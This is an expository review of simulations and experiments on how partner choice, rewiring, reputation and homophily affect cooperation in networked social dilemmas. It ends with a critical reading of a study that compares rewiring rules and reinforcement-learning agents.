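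Whether rewiring helps can also depend on who copies whom. If a random agent decides whether to copy one of its partners, hubs get many chances to spread their behaviour because they are partners of many agents. If a random agent instead tries to pass its behaviour on to one of its partners, hubs more often receive behaviour from others. *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma* (2017) compares three rules for revising behaviour that gave the same level of cooperation when agents could not switch partners. With switching, faster switching raised cooperation under one rule and lowered it under another. Under the third, switching helped only at moderate speeds, and the paper suggests that very frequent switching gives defectors more opportunities to find cooperative partners.

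### When a hub starts to defect

The same popularity makes cooperation vulnerable. If a cooperator with twelve cooperating partners starts to defect, its income in the donation game rises from 600 to 1,200, and each partner loses 100. The partners now see a very rich defector and are likely to copy it unless they drop it first. If they copy it, their own partners face the same choice.

Imitation is noisy in many models, so a cooperating hub may switch to defection even when it earns more than its partners. In the main runs of Khoo and colleagues, a cooperator that earns 20 points more than a defecting partner still has a 12% chance of copying that partner when it compares their payoffs. A cooperator gets 20 points from 20 ties to other cooperators.

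Reputation can make things worse if it responds slowly. If a score counts every past act of cooperation, a hub that has cooperated for 1,000 steps keeps its 1,000 points after it starts to defect. An agent that cooperated in 800 of those steps must cooperate 200 more times to catch up. Until then, agents who choose partners by reputation will favor the defecting hub over the cooperator, both when they drop partners and when they seek new ones. Older acts should therefore count for less, and Fu and colleagues studied the effect of discounting them.

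Reputation can stabilise the behaviour of hubs, the agents with many ties, when it keeps up with what they do. *Partner selections in public goods games with constant group size* (2009) studies agents on a fixed network, where some have more ties than others, who choose which neighbours to play with in a group. Some hubs switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting when agents chose partners by number of ties. Choosing by reputation prevented this, because defection could lower a hub's reputation and make it a less attractive partner, while cooperation drew more partners. Defectors could also use reputation to pick their groups.

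### Choosing which existing ties to use

In that model, the network stays fixed and only the set of ties in use changes. *Edge Games* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea further by treating the ties as the players. Its example is a delivery network of warehouses, drones and transfer hubs, where each node can work with at most four neighbours. A drone with eleven neighbours has 2,048 possible combinations of partners, while a tie has only two options, active ("cooperate") or inactive ("defect").

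Each tie takes part in two public goods games, one at each end, with the other ties there. An active tie contributes to both. In each game, the model multiplies the total contribution by a factor r and divides the result equally among all k ties at that end, including the inactive ones. An active tie therefore gets back r/k of its own contribution. If r is larger than k, it gets back more than it contributes, so every tie does best to be active. On uneven networks, r has to exceed the largest number of ties at any node.

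If nodes can handle only a limited number of partners, r must also not be too large. When a node exceeds its limit, nobody at that node receives anything, but active ties still incur their cost. On networks where every node has k ties, Wu and colleagues find that r should lie between k and 2k. The upper bound makes sense because a tie with an overloaded node at one end loses its cost there and makes a profit of r/k − 1 times that cost at the other end. When r exceeds 2k, the profit is larger than the loss, so the tie stays active and the node stays overloaded. For networks where nodes have different numbers of ties, they set r separately for each node, between one and two times its number of ties.

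These rules are useful for allocating work, but we can learn little from them about cooperator-seeking. When r > k and there is no limit on partners, there is no social dilemma, because a tie gains by cooperating whatever the others do. The nodes have no behaviour or reputations, so there are no defectors who could seek out cooperators. No one forms new ties, at random or otherwise.

### Ties that change blindly

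In random reconnection, the choice of new partner is random, but agents usually still decide which tie to give up. Antonioni and Tomassini (2011), in *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, made both random. They started from networks with a few large hubs, which had supported cooperation well in earlier simulations, and changed the ties without regard to anyone's behaviour. In one version they redrew the whole network at intervals. In another they picked two ties at random and swapped their ends, so that A–B and C–D might become A–D and C–B.

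The table gives the average share of agents who cooperated at the end, over a wide range of prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Half the agents cooperated at the start.

| | Fixed ties | Ties change at a tenth of the rate of behaviour | Ties and behaviour change at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network redrawn | 13.1% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Ends of two ties swapped | 13.1% | 5.5% | 1.7% |

Even slow changes therefore reduced cooperation substantially. The averages are all low because they include payoffs under which cooperation has little chance on any network. When agents copied the neighbour with the highest payoff instead of imitating more gradually, cooperation was already rare, and redrawing the network lowered it only from 3.0% to 2.1%.

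The version with swapped ends is more informative because every agent keeps the same number of ties. Hubs remain hubs and cooperation still collapses, so cooperators need more than a large number of partners. On the fixed network, cooperating hubs were mostly surrounded by cooperators and had ties to other cooperating hubs. Swapping gradually removed the ties between hubs and kept changing the hubs' neighbours. A cooperator that had converted its neighbours to cooperation would lose them and get others, some of whom defected. Antonioni and Tomassini consider this turnover the main cause of the decline.

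They also tried a more realistic kind of change, in which popular agents were more likely both to lose and to gain ties. Cooperation fell in much the same way.

Changing ties without regard to partners' behavior breaks good ties as readily as bad ones. The model that Lee and colleagues reran also draws new partners at random, but a tie between two cooperators lasts as long as both keep cooperating. A player can waste a move by drawing another defector, but a cooperator cannot lose a cooperating partner this way.

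## When does linking to similar agents help cooperation?

An agent that seeks cooperators has to know how strangers have behaved. Often it knows only what they look like, how they speak or which group they belong to. It can still choose partners similar to itself, but this helps cooperation only if similar agents tend to behave alike.

### Similar behaviour and similar traits

When agents link to others that behave as they do, cooperators gain cooperating partners directly. In the tie-counting model, every such move raised assortment. If agents instead link to others that share a trait, assortment depends on how strongly that trait correlates with cooperation.

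Suppose half of a population wears red hats and half wears blue hats, and everyone links only to agents with the same colour of hat. A share $f_R$ of the reds and a share $f_B$ of the blues cooperate, and f is the share in the whole population. Assortment is then

$$p_C - p_D = \frac{(f_R-f_B)^2}{4f(1-f)}$$

If 90% of reds and 10% of blues cooperate, assortment is 0.64. This is enough to favour cooperation when b/c is 2, which requires assortment above 0.5. If the shares are 80% and 20%, assortment is 0.36, which is too low. If both colours cooperate equally often, assortment is zero, no matter how strictly agents keep to their own colour.

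Defectors earn more than cooperators within each colour, even with 90% and 10%. With b = 100 and c = 50, agents earn the following per tie.

| | Red hat | Blue hat | Average over both colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 40 | −40 | 32 |
| **Defector** | 90 | 10 | 18 |

Cooperators earn more than defectors on average only because nine in ten cooperators wear red hats. Defectors in red hats earn the most. If other agents copy them, or if some red-hatted cooperators start to defect, a red hat becomes a less reliable sign of cooperation. If the blues don't change, defectors earn as much as cooperators on average once the share of reds who cooperate falls to about 80%. When only 40% of reds cooperate, a red-hatted cooperator loses 10 units per tie, while a red-hatted defector earns 40.

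A new marker can restore the sorting. If a few cooperators put on green hats and link only to each other, they earn 50 units per tie, which is now more than any red-hatted agent earns. Others then gain by copying both the hat and the behaviour. In general, a new group of cooperators earns b − c per tie, which is more than defectors in an old group earn once the share of cooperators there drops below 1 − c/b. Defectors will then start wearing green hats too. The long-run level of cooperation therefore depends on how fast new markers appear and how fast defectors adopt them.

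### The tag model

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated a cycle of this kind. Each of their 100 agents has a tolerance and a marker called a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. When agent A meets agent B, A helps only if their tags differ by no more than A's tolerance. Helping adds 1 to B's score and subtracts 0.1 from A's. Each agent gets three chances to help per generation, with recipients drawn at random, so tags affect whom agents help but not whom they meet. Agents have no memory. At the end of a generation, each agent compares its score with another random agent's, and the one with the higher score leaves an offspring. The offspring inherits its parent's tag and tolerance, but has a 10% chance of a random new tag and a 10% chance of a slightly altered tolerance.

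Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents took 73.6% of their chances to help. In a typical run, agents with low tolerance spread at first because they received help from more tolerant agents and gave less themselves, and by generation 70 the donation rate had dropped to 43%. Then a small group with nearly identical tags grew, because its members helped one another, until it made up 75–80% of the population.

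Within a dominant group of this kind, little keeps tolerance low, and it drifts upwards. Eventually a mutant appears whose tag is close enough to the others' for them to help it, but whose tolerance is too low for it to help them. It scores well and has many offspring, and the donation rate falls. But the offspring share a tag, so they help each other. As they replace the old group, the donation rate recovers.

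The result holds only in favourable settings. With two chances to give per generation instead of three, the donation rate was 4.3%. Raising the cost of giving from 0.1 to 0.3 made no difference, but at 0.5 the rate was 24.7% and at 0.6 it was 2.2%.

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that these agents had to help any agent with an identical tag, because tolerance could not fall below zero. Up to 97% of a dominant group had identical tags. Roberts and Sherratt reran the model but let tolerance fall slightly below zero, which made an agent refuse everyone. The donation rate fell to 1.48%. A mutant could now keep the group's tag and receive help without giving any. Its offspring inherited both the tag and the refusal, so they didn't help each other either, and they formed no new cooperative group.

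In their reply, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod confirmed the collapse but attributed it to how often this version produces agents that never give. The bias is strong. About 5% of the offspring of zero-tolerance agents refuse everyone, because each offspring whose tolerance changes has an even chance of becoming a refuser. If refusers arose less often, or if refusal were a separate inherited trait, cooperation could still emerge. They accepted that defectors can invade any group, but argued that overall cooperation depends on whether new groups of cooperators form quickly enough. This is reasonable, but the reply gives no donation rates, so we can't tell how rare refusers would have to be for cooperation to emerge.

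Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, found the model even more fragile. In the original, an agent donated if the difference between its tag and the recipient's was less than or equal to its tolerance. When they required the difference to be strictly less, agents with zero tolerance no longer had to help their exact copies, and giving disappeared under every setting they tried. When they instead fixed everyone's tolerance at zero and broke ties in score at random, agents still gave 75% of the time, so graded similarity had contributed nothing. Adding very slight noise to inherited tags cut the rate to about 4%, though such noise should hardly matter if agents help others who are merely similar.

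The simulations show cooperation within families of exact copies that have to help each other, which Roberts and Sherratt describe as a form of kin selection. These results aren't good evidence that strangers who look alike will cooperate. A marker is more useful if it is hard for defectors to copy, and Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod suggest language or accent as examples. Agents that can rewire also have a protection that agents in the tag model lack. After using the marker to choose a stranger, they can drop that partner if it defects.

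### Why agents might prefer their own kind

The hat example and the tag model both take a preference for similar partners for granted. Fu, Nowak and colleagues (2012), in *The Evolution of Homophily*, asked when such a preference, known as homophily, would evolve. Each agent in their model has one of M traits and a probability p of looking for a partner with the same trait. Otherwise it looks for one with a different trait. Agents meet at random and interact only if this suits both. Each of them then gets a payoff s if their traits match and d if they differ. Successful agents spread both their preference and their trait. If payoffs have only a weak effect on who reproduces, the average agent comes to favour its own kind when

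$$s > Kd, \qquad K = \frac{\nu(\mu+\nu+2)(M-1)}{\nu(\mu+\nu+2)+(\mu+2\nu+3)M}$$

Here μ and ν are the expected numbers of random changes in preference and in trait over N births, where N is the number of agents. If both are 3, K is 1 with four traits and 0.5 with two. With two traits, homophily can therefore evolve even if interacting with unlike partners gives almost twice the payoff of interacting with similar ones. This is partly because agents with a common trait easily find a match, and partly because seeking unlike partners is futile if those partners want only their own kind.

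Fu, Nowak and colleagues also estimated p from data on people, dolphins, colobus monkeys and zebras, for traits such as sex and age. The estimates ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, where 0.5 means no preference.

In the model's game, both sides gain from every interaction and nobody can defect, so it is not a social dilemma. The model may explain why agents prefer their own kind before cooperation becomes an issue, but it gives no reason to think this preference makes them cooperate.

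Ramazi, Cao and Weissing (2016), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Homophily and Heterophily*, doubt that homophily evolves so easily. They point out that the average p in the earlier model was often only 0.51 or 0.52. In their own simulations, with ten traits, agents looked either only for similar partners or only for different ones. Both types started out equally common, and homophily took over only if s was about seven times d. When they added agents that would interact with anyone, these did at least as well as the choosy ones. Homophily then survived only where the whole population had ended up with one trait, so seeking similar partners excluded nobody.

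This is expected when every interaction gives a positive payoff, because turning a partner away only lowers an agent's total payoff. In the donation game, a cooperator that turns away a defector avoids losing c. Being selective can therefore help in that game, provided that the trait agents use to choose partners is correlated with cooperation.

### Sorting by several traits

People who share a language may work in different places, and colleagues may have different religions. Chen, Chen and Fu (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, give each agent two traits. For each trait, the agent plays a separate game with everyone who shares it, and it may cooperate in one game and defect in the other. Its payoffs from the two games add up, and successful agents can spread their behaviour to anyone in the population. If selection is weak, it favours cooperation in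 a game when

$$\sigma R + S > T + \sigma P$$

where σ reflects how much the trait sorts agents by behaviour. With σ = 1 there is no sorting, and the donation game can't meet the condition. If the two traits are independent and change separately, the condition for the donation game becomes

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{r-1}\left[h+\frac{r\,(h^2-\nu-1)}{\nu h}\right], \qquad h = \mu+\nu+2$$

Here r is the number of values the trait can take, such as the number of hat colours. μ and ν again count random changes, but now μ is for changes in behaviour and ν is for changes in the trait.

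When μ = 2 and ν = 1, the rates in some of the paper's simulations, b/c has to exceed 14.2 with two colours, 9.4 with three, 5.7 with ten and 4.6 with unlimited colours. More colours help because they divide the population into smaller groups, so a defector in one group can exploit fewer cooperators.

The formula also quantifies how changing markers can restore cooperation. With three colours and μ = 2, raising ν from 1 to 3 lowers the threshold from 9.4 to 6.7, but raising ν further to 10 increases the threshold to 9.0. This is because some movement between groups lets cooperators escape defectors, but too much mixes them together again.

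Surprisingly, each game has its own threshold even though agents add up their payoffs from both. A second trait matters to the first game only if it restricts which values the first trait can take. Cooperation then depends on how many values are still open to an agent, so such restrictions make it harder. Chen, Chen and Fu also merged the two games into one. Conditions were at least as good for cooperation as under the more helpful trait alone if partners had to match on both traits, but worse if a match on either trait was enough.

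In these thresholds, "favours" means only that agents cooperate more than half the time on average. Random changes alone would produce cooperation half the time. When selection is stronger, the games can also no longer be treated separately. Chen, Chen and Fu paired a prisoner's dilemma with a snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the best reply to a defector. At intermediate strengths of selection, agents cooperated less in each game than when it was the only one.

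### Grouping people by what they contribute

Experimenters have sorted people by behaviour in public goods games. Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) did this in *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*. Each member of a group of four divided $10 between a private and a shared account, and every dollar in the shared account paid each member 40 cents. Contributing a dollar therefore cost the giver 60 cents and earned the other three $1.20 in total. After every three rounds, the 16 people in a session saw each other's average contributions and could pay a small fee to rank the others as future partners. The software then grouped people who had ranked each other highly.

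People contributed $7.00 on average, compared with $3.80 in groups that never changed. The earlier a group formed, the more its members contributed. This could happen without participants looking for people like themselves, because a match depended on both sides, as it did when cooperators could refuse defectors in the tie-counting model.

In *Near-Efficient Equilibria in Contribution-Based Competitive Grouping*, Gunnthorsdottir, Vragov and colleagues (2010) assigned people to groups instead of letting them choose partners. They ranked people by how much they contributed and grouped them in that order, so the biggest contributors shared the proceeds with each other. In theory, this has two stable outcomes, one in which nobody contributes and one in which nearly everybody does.

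Applying their rule to 16 people with Page and colleagues' payoffs shows why the word "nearly" is needed. If all 16 contribute $10, each earns $16. But someone who gives nothing still shares a group with three full contributors and earns $22, so full contribution by everyone can't last.

Now suppose that two people give nothing and 14 give everything. The last group consists of the two free riders and two contributors whom the organisers pick by lot. A contributor earns $16 in a good group and $8 in the last one, or about $14.90 on average. A contributor who gave nothing instead would certainly land in the last group, with only one contributor left in it, and would earn $14. The free riders earn $18 each and would average $15.20 if they contributed, so nobody gains by changing their choice. Sorting by current behaviour gives even selfish people a reason to contribute, which sorting by hat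 colour can't do because defecting doesn't change a person's hat colour.

Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) surveyed 62 papers on group formation in social dilemmas. In their meta-analysis, people cooperated no more when participants formed the groups than when the experimenter did, and cooperators were no more likely to end up with like-minded partners. The studies differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't rule out a benefit from choosing partners, but it suggests that people respond more to who is in their group than to who formed it.

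Contributions are also an imperfect guide to how cooperative someone is, because a cooperative person in a stingy group may stop giving and then look like a free rider. The simulation study *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* examines this problem by adding a network in which agents also interact in pairs, which makes it easier to tell who is cooperative. Grouping agents by contribution worked as intended when the network already linked cooperative agents to each other, and those agents cooperated more easily when the network was more segregated.

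### Grouping people by label

Labels such as ethnicity or religion are usually visible from the start but need not be related to cooperation. In *Homophily and segregation in cooperative networks*, Melamed, Munn and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of similarity with a large online experiment and a simulation. Homophily raised cooperation even after they accounted for other important influences. It also guided people's choice of new partners, which made networks more clustered and separated the groups. If both groups cooperate equally, the assortment condition can't explain the rise. People may instead treat members of their own group better, in which case the shared label causes cooperation rather than identifying people who would have cooperated anyway.

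People sort by labels even when the labels are trivial. Chen, Lane and McDonald (2024), in *Social Identity in Network Formation*, divided 384 participants into 32 societies of 12. Each society had two groups of six, based on which of two Bach works people preferred, and group members chatted online before the game. Participants played 25 rounds of a public goods game with their network neighbours. They knew what each existing neighbour had contributed in the last round, but could see only a stranger's label and ID. Both people had to agree to a new tie.

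Participants preferred to invite members of their own group, though less so as the game went on. Which neighbours they dropped depended on how easily ties could change. When each pair had a 30% chance per round of being allowed to change its tie, people mainly dropped free riders, regardless of group. When the chance was 80%, they tended to drop members of the other group, and networks became more segregated. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected more contact to weaken the bias.

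The payoffs may have contributed to this segregation. They were highest with five neighbours, and each participant had exactly five fellow group members. Linking to one's whole group and nobody else was therefore an obvious way to reach the best number of neighbours, and high mobility made this easier. A version with larger groups, such as groups of eight, would show how much of the segregation was due to hostility to the other group.

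People can also sort themselves by differences other than group labels. Charness and colleagues (2014) let people choose groups in a public goods game when participants differed in both starting money and a group identity created by a shared task. According to Chen, Lane and McDonald's summary, people sorted themselves more by money than by identity.

### What the sorting costs

Agents that choose partners by label turn away cooperators who have the wrong label. In the hat example, a cooperator in a blue hat loses 40 units per tie while one in a red hat gains 40, although both behave the same way. Such divisions can last. In Chen, Lane and McDonald's experiment, half of the societies started with all ties inside the groups and half with all ties between them. After 25 rounds, the societies that started segregated were still more segregated than the others.

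Sorting by behaviour treats cooperators alike, but it can cut defectors off from cooperators they could copy. If agents copy only their neighbours, a defector whose neighbours all defect will keep defecting, and in a perfectly sorted network the share of cooperators does not change. A few ties between cooperators and defectors can help cooperation spread. Suppose a cooperator has four cooperating partners and one defecting partner, whose other four partners all defect. In the donation game with b = 100 and c = 50, the cooperator earns 150 units and the defector earns 100. Under the imitation rule with K = 50, the defector has a 73% chance of copying the cooperator when it compares their earnings, while the cooperator has a 27% chance of copying the defector when it makes the same comparison.

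Chiang and Takahashi (2011), in *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, found a similar trade-off in simulations of agents that repay help by helping someone else. Strong homophily by behaviour ensured that cooperators had an advantage, but cooperation spread further when the network also contained some ties between unlike agents. Homophily doesn't limit the spread of cooperation this way in the tag model or in Chen, Chen and Fu's model, because agents there can copy anyone in the population, including those they would never play with. Whether linking to similar agents keeps defectors defecting thus depends on whether they can see how well cooperators do elsewhere.

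Some populations may need homophily only temporarily. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (2022) models public goods games in which benefits don't rise in proportion to contributions. Kin-based homophily helped cooperation get started, and cooperation could persist after homophily declined, sometimes even after it vanished. This can happen if, for example, a group gets nothing until enough of its members contribute, because each member's contribution may then be decisive. Cooperation can't persist this way in the donation game, where cooperators earn less per tie than defectors once assortment falls below c/b.

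## What happened when the three rules were tested side by side?

Most earlier comparisons tested one way of finding partners against random choice, each in a different model. Weng and Lee ran all three rules in the same simulation and varied the rewiring interval, the number of rounds between chances to rewire. "Find Cooperator" worked best when agents could rewire every round, and "Find Similar Agent" worked best when they could rewire every ten rounds. At long intervals, neither rule beat random reconnection unless agents also learned when to drop a partner.

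### The game and the network

Weng and Lee used a donation game with b = 1 + D and c = D, where D is the strength of the dilemma, so two cooperators always earn 1 each. They compared the rules at D = 0.18, where b/c is about 6.6 and cooperators earn more per tie than defectors if assortment exceeds about 0.15. That threshold was 0.5 in Shirado and colleagues' experiment, so Weng and Lee's dilemma is fairly mild.

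The number of agents with k ties follows a power law, proportional to $k^{-3}$, so agents with twice as many ties are about one-eighth as common. Agents have at least two ties and four on average, while a few hubs have far more. The simulations used 10,000 to 100,000 agents and usually lasted 100,000 rounds. At the start, agents were equally likely to cooperate or defect. Weng and Lee measured cooperation as the share of cooperative actions in the last 5,000 rounds.

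None of the conditions kept the network fixed, so we can't tell how much cooperation there would have been without rewiring. Agents follow their Q-learning scores for each neighbour, except for the 2% of the time when they try a random action, so they can defect against a single defector. This might sustain some cooperation by itself. At D = 0.18, an agent that defects against a cooperating partner gains 0.18 at once. If the partner's response ends mutual cooperation for one round, the agent loses 1 in the next round, which is worth 0.9 after discounting.

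### Who could leave, and whom they looked for

The first comparison fixed agents' chance of breaking a tie at 10% and varied only the reconnection rule. It isn't clear which agents could break ties. Weng and Lee say only exploited cooperators can rewire when they describe Q-learning, but they don't repeat this restriction for the fixed-chance conditions or for the other learner they tested.

The restriction probably applies throughout, since the paper presents it as part of the rewiring mechanism. If it didn't apply to the fixed-chance conditions, good ties would be short-lived too. With an interval of one round, a tie between two cooperators would have a 19% chance of breaking every round, because either side could end it.

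An agent can cooperate with some neighbours and defect against others, so it can be a victim in one tie and still count as a defector under the 50% cut-off. Suppose an agent cooperates with one neighbour and defects against three others. If the first neighbour defects, the agent may end that tie and look for a new partner. Its cooperation rate is 25%, so it looks for another defector under Find Similar Agent, whereas it looks for a cooperator under Find Cooperator.

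The cut-off also means that records only roughly predict how a new partner will behave. An agent with a record of 60% counts as a cooperator but might defect against a newcomer.

### Results with a fixed chance of leaving

Both targeted rules produced substantially more cooperation than random reconnection when agents could rewire at short to moderate intervals. Find Cooperator reached nearly full cooperation when agents could rewire every round. Its advantage shrank as the interval grew, until it did no better than the baseline. Find Similar Agent did best at an interval of 10 rounds and worse at an interval of 1. Beyond 10, it also approached the baseline.

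The decline at long intervals is unsurprising, because agents move too rarely for the reconnection rule to make much difference. An exploited agent has a 10% chance of leaving at each opportunity, so it takes ten opportunities to leave on average. That is ten rounds at an interval of 1, 1,000 rounds at an interval of 100, and 100,000 rounds at an interval of 10,000, which is the usual length of a run.

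Learning may make this worse. An agent loses 0.18 a round by cooperating with a defector and nothing by defecting, so an exploited agent can soon learn to defect against that neighbour. If only exploited cooperators may rewire, it can then no longer leave. Agents that can rewire every round have a chance to leave before this happens, but those that must wait 1,000 rounds will often have settled into mutual defection. The restriction then keeps both sides there unless one of them happens to cooperate just before a chance to rewire. Weng and Lee didn't test this explanation, but they could do so by also letting agents leave after mutual defection.

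### Why might similarity-seeking peak at 10?

Weng and Lee suggest that the peak reflects a good match between how agents choose partners and how often they rewire. This restates the result without explaining it, and they ran no test to distinguish between possible causes.

The labels may be too noisy when agents rewire every round, though this is conjecture. For example, suppose an agent with four neighbours cooperates 70% of the time, and one neighbour has just exploited it. After one round, its record covers only four actions, and there is a 22% chance that it cooperated in no more than half of them. After ten rounds, the record covers 40 actions, and this chance is below 1%. A cooperative agent with such a record would look for a defector under Find Similar Agent but would still look for a cooperator under Find Cooperator, which could explain why Find Cooperator doesn't have this problem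 at an interval of 1.

How long the noise lasts depends on which actions count towards the record, and the methods don't specify this. If every action since the start counts, labels become reliable within a few dozen rounds, and the noise could matter only through its effect on early moves. If only actions since the last chance to rewire count, labels at an interval of 1 stay noisy for the whole run. One test would be to let agents rewire every round but label them by their last ten rounds. If similarity-seeking then did as well as it does at an interval of 10, noisy labels would be the likely cause of its worse results at an interval of 1.

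The location of the peak is also uncertain. The intervals Weng and Lee discuss are powers of ten, so the best interval could be 4 or 40.

### Learning when to break a tie

Weng and Lee then replaced the fixed 10% chance with one of two learning methods. The first is again Q-learning, using the second set of scores described earlier, which are based on an agent's total payoff from a neighbour since its last chance to rewire.

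Long intervals make these totals informative. Suppose a neighbour exploits an agent in 100 of 10,000 rounds and both defect in the rest. The agent's total is −18. If its scores start at zero, the score for staying falls to −1.8 after one update, and the agent prefers to leave at the next opportunity.

The other method is the Bush-Mosteller model, which Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in the 1950s. A learner of this kind has an aspiration, a payoff it regards as good enough. As Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, describe it, the learner repeats an action that paid more than this and otherwise switches. In Weng and Lee's version, an agent has a probability p of breaking a tie. It compares the payoff r from that neighbour with its aspiration A:

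$$s = \tanh[\beta(r-A)]$$

The result s lies between −1 (very disappointed) and 1 (very satisfied), and β sets how strongly the agent reacts. If the agent kept the tie last time, its new probability of breaking it is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} p - ps & \text{if } s \ge 0\\ p-(1-p)s & \text{if } s<0\end{cases}$$

Satisfaction therefore lowers p and disappointment raises it. With β = 2 and A = 1.1, the values Weng and Lee used, a payoff of zero gives s ≈ −0.98. An agent with p = 0.3 would then be 98% likely to leave.

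In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) used the same equations for the decision to cooperate or defect. Their simulated players on rings cooperated more with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones only when b/c was large and each player had few neighbours. Rand and colleagues had found a similar pattern in experiments with people. Ezaki and Masuda suggested that this kind of learning might also explain why people cooperate more when they can choose their partners.

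*Enhancing cooperation in dynamic networks through reinforcement-learning-based rewiring strategies* (Lee, Chen and Shi, 2025) combined Bush-Mosteller learning with rewiring. Players used the payoffs from their neighbours to adjust both their probability of cooperating and their ties. Rewiring significantly raised cooperation and average payoffs. Players that prioritised rewiring over changing their own behaviour formed more stable cooperative structures. Cooperation was also higher when players reacted strongly to payoffs and had a suitable aspiration level. *Evolution of cooperation on reinforcement-learning driven-adaptive networks* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used a separate model and also found more cooperation when agents learned to change their ties. Weng and Lee's study adds a comparison of the two learners and of the ways to find a new partner.

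### Results with learned leaving

The table summarises the results at D = 0.18.

| How agents decide to break a tie | Random reconnection | Find Cooperator | Find Similar Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed 10% chance** | Baseline | Nearly full cooperation at an interval of 1, then a decline to the baseline | Best at 10, close to the baseline at longer intervals |
| **Q-learning** | High at most intervals, with a dip at 100 | Above 80% at every interval | Above 80% at every interval |
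| **Bush-Mosteller** | Moderate, with a dip at intermediate intervals | Dips at moderate intervals such as 1,000, partly recovers at 10,000 | Dips at moderate intervals such as 1,000, partly recovers at 10,000 |

Agents using Q-learning cooperated a great deal even when they drew new partners at random. Targeting mattered most around an interval of 100, where it prevented the dip in cooperation. It made little difference whether agents looked for cooperators or for similar agents. This would make sense if most of the agents that moved had cooperative records, because the two rules are the same for those agents.

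The Bush-Mosteller learner did worse than the Q-learner, although with either targeted rule it still beat the baseline at every interval. Weng and Lee attribute the gap to Q-learning's ability to take later rewards into account. That may be part of the reason, but the Bush-Mosteller agents also made random decisions 20% of the time, compared with 2% for the Q-learners. An agent that acts at random more often will break more good ties and keep more bad ones, regardless of what it has learned.

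The aspiration of 1.1 may also have put the Bush-Mosteller learner at a disadvantage. Weng and Lee call r the "periodic payoff", which could mean the average payoff per round or the total since the last chance to rewire. If r is the average, an agent whose partner always cooperates can earn 1 by cooperating and 1.18 by defecting, so only defecting meets the aspiration. If r is the total, the aspiration becomes easier to meet as the interval between chances to rewire grows. At an interval of 1,000 rounds, two rounds of mutual cooperation and 998 of mutual defection would meet it. Weng and Lee also describe A as constant in one place and as a factor that updates the aspiration in another.

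Other work suggests that the choice of aspiration can decide the outcome. In *Aspiration-induced reconnection in spatial public goods game* (2012), cooperation did best when agents had intermediate aspirations and died out when aspirations were very low or very high. Lee, Chen and Shi also found that some aspirations worked better than others. Since Weng and Lee report only one aspiration value, they show only that Q-learning beats one version of the Bush-Mosteller learner.

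The tests also lack a simpler comparison, a condition in which exploited agents always leave. Q-learners can learn to leave an exploitative tie almost every time, while agents in the fixed-chance conditions leave only one time in ten. Q-learning might therefore do better simply because agents leave bad partners sooner. The added condition would show how much the learning itself contributes. It would be especially useful at long intervals, where an agent that misses a chance to leave waits thousands of rounds for another.

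### What did the agents learn?

Weng and Lee publish a sample of the scores their agents learned. The columns show how many of the two agents cooperated in the last round.

| Choice | Neither cooperated | One cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Defect | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Rewire | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Do not rewire | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

These scores don't fit the cooperation that Weng and Lee report. An agent that followed the scores would always defect, and it would stay after mutual defection and leave after mutual cooperation. By contrast, the Q-learners in Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini's study learned Out-for-Tat, which stays with partners who cooperate and leaves those who defect.

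The columns may be in the wrong order. Weng and Lee code cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, so if their program adds the two actions, a sum of 0 means that both agents cooperated. Reversing the columns would make the rewiring scores sensible, because agents would stay after mutual cooperation and leave after mutual defection. But defection would still score higher than cooperation everywhere.

The scores are also very low for a lasting partnership. If an agent earns 1 in every round and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9, its score for cooperating should approach 10. Starting from zero, that score would pass 0.15 in the second round of mutual cooperation. So the sample can't come from a pair that had cooperated for long, and we can't use it to explain how such pairs kept cooperating.

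### The dip at intermediate intervals

Weng and Lee also mapped cooperation across many intervals and dilemma strengths, using 50,000 agents and runs of 10 million rounds. When agents could rewire every round, cooperation exceeded 90% for most values of D up to about 0.18 and then fell gradually. At an interval of 100, cooperation dropped sharply, particularly once D exceeded 0.15. At an interval of 10,000, it partly recovered, but only when the dilemma was mild.

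It isn't clear which reconnection rule produced this map. The methods describe Q-learners that look for similar agents, but in the side-by-side test that combination stayed above 80% at every interval. Q-learning with random reconnection dipped at 100, which Weng and Lee describe as consistent with their earlier results. The map therefore probably shows agents that chose new partners at random. If so, either targeted rule can largely prevent the dip, at least at D = 0.18.

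According to Weng and Lee, the dip occurs because neither of two ways to sustain cooperation works well at intermediate intervals. Agents that rewire often can escape defectors quickly, and agents that seldom rewire have time to build good relationships. The paper's runs fit this account, since at an interval of 100 cooperation fell early on and recovered only after about 10,000 rounds.

The speed of learning might determine where the dip lies, though this too is conjecture. With the learning rate and discount factor that Weng and Lee used, an agent's score for cooperating with a steady partner moves about 63% of the way to its final value in 100 rounds. At an interval of 100, agents may therefore lose partners about when they have learned how to treat them. If this is the cause, the dip should move to longer intervals when agents learn more slowly. In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure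 Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Fan, Leung and Turrini also found that the relative speed of rewiring and play matters for agents that learn both.

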